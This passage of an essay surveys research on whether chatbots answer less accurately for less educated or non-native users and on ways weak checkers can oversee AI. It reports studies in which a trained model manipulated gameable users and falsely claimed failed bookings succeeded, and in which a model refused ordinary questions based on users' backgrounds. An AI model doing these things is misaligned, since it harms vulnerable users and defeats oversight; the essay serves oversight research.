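Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tried to reproduce the effect with six models and 750 reasoning problems in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). Accuracy fell by about one percentage point with either kind of biography, and was 0.1 points higher for the less educated users than for the more educated ones. Neither kind of biography made a statistically significant difference.

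With about 4,500 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the average difference is roughly 1.5 points, so the result is good evidence against a large effect on reasoning across these models. But for any one model the margin is nearly 4 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The study also replaced the misconception questions with problems in areas such as arithmetic and common sense. Arithmetic problems can't show whether a model repeats popular myths to people it takes to be uneducated.

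In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) reused the misconception questions and added 1,000 science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 with user biographies that varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

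Those biographies differed in many ways besides education. One described a Harvard neuroscientist who plays the violin, and another a Texan who fixes old cars and says he "didn't get much schoolin'". The researchers acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the effect. In a smaller experiment, they wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

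| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
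| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The user's education made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. Claude was about 2.5 points less accurate for the less educated American than for the more educated one. For the Iranian users, that gap was 11 points on misconceptions and 25 on science. Llama 3 did much worse on science with any of these biographies than with none, and it was more accurate for the less educated American than for the more educated one.

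Other biographies gave somewhat different results. In a separate experiment on country of origin, GPT-4 was 2–3 points less accurate on science for less educated users from the US, Iran and China. Claude's accuracy on science for less educated Iranians was about 80%, a much smaller drop than in the table. Since the effect changes this much when the biography is rewritten, it probably depends on more than the user's education.

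The results of Vaugrante and colleagues don't directly contradict those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues. Both groups tested Claude 3 Opus and the same small Llama 3 model, but Claude's largest drops in the original study were for foreign users, and the replication varied only education. The replication also let models work through a problem before answering, while the original study told them to give only one of the answer choices.

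All these models are more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the accuracy test on the leading models of 2026. Studies of newer models have measured other things. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked five recent models 50 medical questions as an anonymous user, a patient, a physician or a researcher. Stating any of the three identities made answers about 45% longer, but the researchers didn't compare the answers' accuracy. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) measures whether models present the same facts to different people, but not whether those facts are true.

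### Explanations that don't involve checking

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which the researchers counted as incorrect answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village. Refusing to explain ovulation or nuclear power to someone because of their background is condescending and unfair, but unlike with a hidden error, the user can see that the answer is missing.

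Imitation may explain some of the wrong answers. Language models first learn to predict how a text continues, and a clumsy or uninformed passage often continues in the same way. *TruthfulQA* found that larger models were less truthful than smaller ones, apparently because they had learned popular misconceptions better. A biography of someone with little schooling might make a model more likely to continue with those misconceptions.

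Some of Claude's replies look very much like imitation of the user. When a user from a Russian village asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Detecting that the user couldn't check the answer would not explain why the model wrote as a villager. In the replication, Llama 3 also imitated a user, answering a man from Memphis with "Shucks! I reckon I can give it a try!" before choosing the correct answer.

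Imitation also affects ordinary writing tasks. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated Chinese users' requests into English at several levels of fluency and gave them to 34 models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but requests with weaker vocabulary and organization led to responses that were weaker in the same ways. Improving one aspect of a request's fluency by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04–0.14 points out of 5. The effect is small and the tasks didn't test facts, but it can occur without the model judging what the user can check.

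A person who knows little about a subject may also ask vaguer questions. Sadi and colleagues removed key details from 142 questions, so one about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions, and their wrong answers were no more likely to contain a phrase like "I think". The researchers didn't study who asks vague questions, but if beginners ask more of them, they will get less accurate answers even from a model that treats everyone alike.

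Irrelevant text can also distract a model, which may be why Llama 3's science score fell by 12 to 23 points with every biography in the table, including those of educated users.

Wrong answers are no less harmful when the model isn't exploiting the user's ignorance. A false claim that comes from imitation or confusion still misleads a newcomer who can't check it.

### Does training reward treating users differently?

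Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may contribute, because raters who know little about a topic probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. But that preference alone would make answers worse for everyone. For a model to treat users differently, the conversation must contain clues about how the person giving feedback will react. Those clues are usually missing when a hired rater judges someone else's conversation, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button has often written all the user messages, which may contain them.

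In Li and colleagues' experiment with a faulty statistics tutor, non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. If a developer trained a model on such reports, the model would be penalized less often for errors in conversations with those users, and it might be able to recognize them from their English. It could then learn to give them worse answers, but the experiment didn't involve any training, so this is only a possibility.

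Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can lead a model to target certain users when conditions favor it. In their main test, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or violence. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior.

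The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving good ratings, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. In an example from the same setting, a trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money.

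Each conversation in this test began with notes about the user, which explicitly described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model didn't need such explicit cues. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, it learned to target them even when the only difference in the notes was that they liked red and the others liked blue. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

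The simulated feedback is a more serious limitation. Another language model played the users and rated the replies, so the ratings probably tracked user type much more consistently than real people's ratings would. The researchers defend the setup by arguing that a small minority of real users might plausibly give this kind of feedback.

The harm was also mostly bad advice rather than factual error. Anyone reading the pharmacist's conversation could see the reply was dangerous, whereas a false claim about a plant disease looks fine to most readers. The closest case to a hidden factual error came from a different test, in which a booking tool always failed, users couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to tell them it had made the booking. But it lied to users in general, because none of them could check.

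An experiment on factual targeting would need users who differ in what they know and rate answers accordingly. Williams and colleagues didn't run one, but their results suggest that overall test scores might not reveal the effect. After training with 2% gameable users, the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) were the same as before. Factual errors could be equally hard to spot. If a chatbot's error rate rose from 10% to 30% for 2% of its users, its overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 10.4%.

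### Taxi drivers and car mechanics

People who sell services sometimes take advantage of customers who can't judge the work. Economists call a service a *credence good* if buyers can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver whose car now works may never know whether it needed the new part.

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers on taxi rides in Athens. Some posed as locals, some as Greeks from elsewhere and some as foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. They were also about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill when a passenger seemed not to know the local fare system.

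In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017) had men and women phone car repair shops for a price. Shops quoted more to callers who mentioned an inflated price than to those who mentioned the typical one. Women received higher quotes than men when callers said they didn't know what the repair should cost, but the difference disappeared when callers mentioned a price. Mentioning a single anchor fact may therefore protect customers by showing the seller that they know something, but a false one can raise the price they are quoted.

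The comparison with chatbots is loose. A taxi driver who takes a longer route knows the direct one and keeps the extra fare. A chatbot may be unable to produce the right answer, and a wrong one brings it no benefit unless its training happened to reward such answers. Drivers can also use long experience to judge passengers by their accent and luggage, while a chatbot may have only one typed question to go on.

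Targeting by a chatbot should also be easier to detect. The researchers in Athens had to pay for every ride, and no two rides were in exactly the same traffic, but anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing only the description of the user.

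## What helps checkers who know only a little?

Checkers who know only a little can catch many more errors by pooling their knowledge with people who know different things. Shorter answers, warnings and AI-written criticism can also help them notice more, but experiments have found modest or mixed benefits. AI helpers often make the same mistakes as the AI they are checking. Looking up randomly chosen claims can find errors that nobody suspected, but it takes a lot of time.

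### Pooling what people know

Suppose six people read the Marie Curie biography, and each knows enough to check a random quarter of its claims. The chance that none of them can check a given claim is 0.75^6, or 18%, so together they can check about 82% of the claims. If each reader notices 60% of the errors they know enough to check, the chance that at least one of them catches a given error is 62%, compared with 15% for a single reader.

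In practice, the facts one person knows are often the ones everyone knows. In the table, each reader still knows a quarter of the claims on average, but a quarter of the claims are famous and the rest are obscure.

| Chance that a reader knows a famous claim | Chance that a reader knows an obscure claim | Claims that at least one of six can check | Errors that at least one of six catches |
|---|---|---|---|
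| 25% | 25% | 82% | 62% |
| 70% | 10% | 60% | 47% |
| 85% | 5% | 45% | 37% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Even in the bottom row, the extra readers raise the catch rate from 15% to 25%, because one may notice what another misses. But four people who each knew a different quarter of the claims would cover all of them, so a historian, a chemist, a doctor and a French archivist would probably make a better group than six chemists.

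The group also has to take a single objection seriously. With 25% coverage, only one or two of the six will know any given fact, so if they reject a claim only when most of them object, they will catch fewer than 1% of errors. But rejecting a claim whenever anyone objects would cause too many false alarms. The reader with one false anchor had a 54% chance of raising a false alarm, and six such readers with different false beliefs would raise at least one 99% of the time. It is better to look up a claim when someone objects to it.

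There is little evidence on pooling the judgments of people who check AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Individuals' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The accuracy of a weighted vote combining several people's answers rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, a gain only about three points larger.

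Discussion may lead a group to disregard what one member knows. In one study, outnumbered judges on panels of similar judges were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, although the reverse was true on more diverse panels. Most of the judgments came from AI models, so human groups may behave differently. Still, it takes little effort to have everyone write down their objections before they talk.

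### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no checker knows the right answer, but each can recognize one wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what causes Panama disease: a fungus, a virus, a bacterium or a worm. Each option has one specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. If they pick the virologist, who says no, they learn that "virus" is wrong, which is called a *complementary label*. If they pick the fungus specialist, who says yes, they learn the right answer.

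Let *K* be the number of options and *A* the AI's true accuracy. When the AI is right, it never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The AI therefore picks the ruled-out option on a share (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1) of the questions. If *q* is the share of questions on which it avoids that option, rearranging gives:

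estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

For example, suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the AI had picked the ruled-out option on 20 of them. Then *q* is 280/300, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 280/300 − 2, or 80%. The estimate counts each exposed error as three errors, for a total of 60.

The estimate is right on average but noisy. In this example, its standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if the researchers had the right answers to 300 questions. Reaching the lower standard error takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions, which is 3.5 times as many here but 71 times for a test with 16 options on which the AI is right 20% of the time.

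The method depends on choosing the specialist at random. If specialists could choose which option to rule out, they might pick the most obviously wrong one, which the AI is unlikely to have chosen. If this halved the errors exposed, the estimated error rate would also halve, from 20% to 10%. The specialists must also be right. If they wrongly rejected the correct option 10% of the time, whether or not the AI had chosen it, the estimated error rate would rise from 20% to 27%.

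Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard exams, mostly with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The combined estimates in the table also use a sample of questions with known answers, and give more weight to the less noisy source.

| Test | Accuracy from the full answer key | Estimate from ruled-out options (± standard error) | Combined estimate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, academic subjects | 78.0% | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
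| MedQA, medicine | 92.7% | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 59.5% | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 44.2% | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |

The estimates are close, but no specialists took part. The researchers generated the labels from answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often a real virologist would be wrong or unsure. The method estimates how often an AI is wrong overall, but it won't find most of the individual errors.

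Yin and colleagues used the same labels to score candidate designs in an automated search for better AI workflows, and the winning designs beat hand-designed ones on three tests. They tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better on validation questions. The comparison with hand-designed workflows doesn't show how much better the search would have done with full answers.

Training against these labels should leave fewer hidden errors than training on ordinary approval, because a randomly chosen specialist can expose an error in any of the options. But this works only if somebody knows about each option and the right answer is one of the options. An ordinary chatbot answer has no list of options, and there may be no obvious specialist for each claim.

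### Shorter answers and constant warnings

Other remedies are meant to raise the noticing rate without changing coverage. Li and colleagues, who built the statistics tutor with planted errors, later tested two changes to how a chatbot writes.

Shorter chatbot answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. Readers can often find such errors by following the argument, so it makes sense that less text would help. But learners who got shorter answers did not consult other sources more, so brevity probably did little to help them catch errors they lacked the knowledge to recognize.

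In the other version, the chatbot always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning attached to every claim doesn't show which claims are wrong, so it can make people more cautious, or put them off using the chatbot, without helping them tell true claims from false ones. Li and colleagues conclude that such warnings need to be more credible.

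Explanations can also be too short to help. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the conclusions but left the reasoning before them intact, so a careful reader could see the mismatch. Participants correctly judged an estimated 25% of the wrong answers with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones.

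A very short explanation may not contain enough to reveal the mismatch. But even the "long" explanations had at most 150 words, and there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, all to different problems, so the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot for reasons other than length.

### Criticism written by AI

An AI-written critique can help checkers notice more errors by pointing to claims that conflict with something they know. When they know nothing relevant, it can give them something to look up.

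Early evidence suggested that AI critiques could help checkers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries of texts, some of which contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People found 45% of these flaws when they could see critiques by an OpenAI model, compared with 27% without help. The share of their criticisms that were valid was about the same, at 71% with help and 73% without. The participants had the original text, though, so they could verify a critique without knowing anything about the subject.

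OpenAI then tried critiques on programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, and OpenAI trained a critic based on GPT-4 to find them. The critic caught more of the planted bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors typically had five years' experience and spent 50 minutes on each review. These reviewers sometimes lacked the relevant knowledge, for example of a particular code library.

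The critic also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did on its own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic had selected the answers in the first group, so the two figures don't measure how much a critique helps on the same answer. But they suggest that a second checker from the same pool may find few of the first one's mistakes.

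Invented criticism matters most to people who know little, because they can't tell it from valid criticism. Suppose a critic flags 70% of the false claims in an answer and 10% of the true ones. In the 20-claim biography with two errors, it will flag 1.4 false claims and 1.8 true ones on average. A reader who believes every flag will therefore reject more true claims than false ones. But a reader who looks up the flagged claims and judges them correctly will find 1.4 errors on average, compared with 0.3 from looking up the same number of claims at random.

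More recent studies with people have had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain from their assistance methods, although arguments for both sides may have helped people resist wrong answers. Carro and colleagues found a clearer benefit from debate. Each participant read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

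In a debate, one side disputes what the other asserts, so even people with no anchor facts have a conflict to notice. But 57.6% is not much better than a coin flip, and the starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. They also report the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

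Stronger AI may make checking harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises tests of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

The benefit of an AI's help may also end once the help is withdrawn. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real and discussed their judgments with an AI. The discussions reduced belief in false news but built no lasting skill at spotting it.

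### Do helpers share the chatbot's blind spots?

One objection to AI critics is that they were trained on much the same text as the chatbot. If the chatbot wrongly attributes Panama disease to a virus, the critic may make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that different models often make the same mistakes. The study compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

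Using a critic from a different company helps only slightly. Models from the same company agreed on their errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this, since they would make two models look wrong in the same way when both were right. As models improve, such cases would make up more of their apparent errors.

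A critic that is wrong on 10% of questions would share about 3% of the chatbot's wrong answers (10% × 33%) if its errors were unrelated to the chatbot's. But hard questions tend to be hard for both. If the critic is wrong on half of the questions that the chatbot gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will endorse 30% of the chatbot's errors. The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues and covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the "half" is an assumption.

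Kim and colleagues also found that when one model judged others using its own answers as the answer key, less accurate models looked better than they were, especially those from the same company as the judge. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known right answers.

Giving human checkers the same help can also make them less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people reviewed a research paper with the same AI-written critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people and one paper, the closer agreement could easily be chance. If the effect is real, six checkers who all start from one critique will be less useful than the pooling calculation suggests, because they will look for the same things. They could avoid this by recording their own objections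 before seeing the critique.

AI critics can still help despite this objection, because a critic that shares 30% of a chatbot's errors may expose many of the others. People and AI also seem to miss different things. When the AAAI-26 conference on AI added AI-written reviews to human ones, 49.4% of survey respondents agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026)). But 34.4% thought the AI had raised important points that the human reviewers had left out. These figures reflect opinions rather than counts of errors, and many of the opinions came from authors judging reviews of their own work.

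The objection is strongest when the chatbot, the critic and the human checkers all share an error, because even long discussion among them is unlikely to reveal it.

### Looking up random claims

An outside source can reveal such an error, but only if someone has a reason to look the claim up. Picking claims at random gives checkers that reason. It also makes the checked claims representative of the rest, which a valid spot check requires.

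In the earlier chatbot example, training removed every error that raters could see and left 7.5 hidden errors in every 100 claims. Someone who looks up 30 random claims from a large set of that chatbot's answers has a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If they skip the quarter of claims that raters can already check, they need to look up only 22 for the same chance.

Around 30 lookups would probably reveal a problem, but estimating the error rate to within about 3 percentage points takes around 300. At 20 minutes per lookup, roughly what Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent on a question, 30 lookups take 10 hours and 300 take 100 hours.

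Random lookups could also change what training rewards. In the earlier scoring example (one point for a specific claim, or minus four if a rater catches an error), a guess with a 50% chance of being right always earned the point on subjects the raters didn't know. If the developer looks up a random share *r* of these guesses, their average score falls to 1 − 2.5*r*. This is negative, and so discourages guessing, only when *r* exceeds 40%.

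A larger penalty can replace most of those lookups. If the developer looks up one claim in ten and deducts 49 points for an error, a false claim scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 49, or −4 on average, the same as if the developer looked up every claim and deducted four points for each error. But nine out of ten false claims still earn a point, so the model needs more examples to learn from. A true claim mistakenly marked false would also lose 49 points, which could teach the model to leave true claims out.

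Even when checkers choose claims at random, some lookups need to go beyond the usual source, to original records or an expert, and the model shouldn't be able to predict which ones. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward covered only the two simplest tests, and after training, human checkers accepted the model's wrong programs more often. Likewise, a model trained against lookups in one encyclopedia would never lose points for repeating the encyclopedia's mistakes or inventing details it doesn't cover. If an encyclopedia lookup takes 5 minutes and a deeper one takes an hour, making one lookup in ten a deeper one raises the average from 5 minutes to 10.5.

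No experiment appears to have tested random lookups as a way to train chatbots or help their users. The closest support is Yin and colleagues' method, which gives the right estimate only because it picks which specialist to ask at random. Random lookups also can't settle claims that good sources omit or get wrong.

Looking up random claims is a slow way to find errors in a single answer. A person about to take a medicine on a chatbot's advice should look up the dose, even if the rest of the answer seems familiar.
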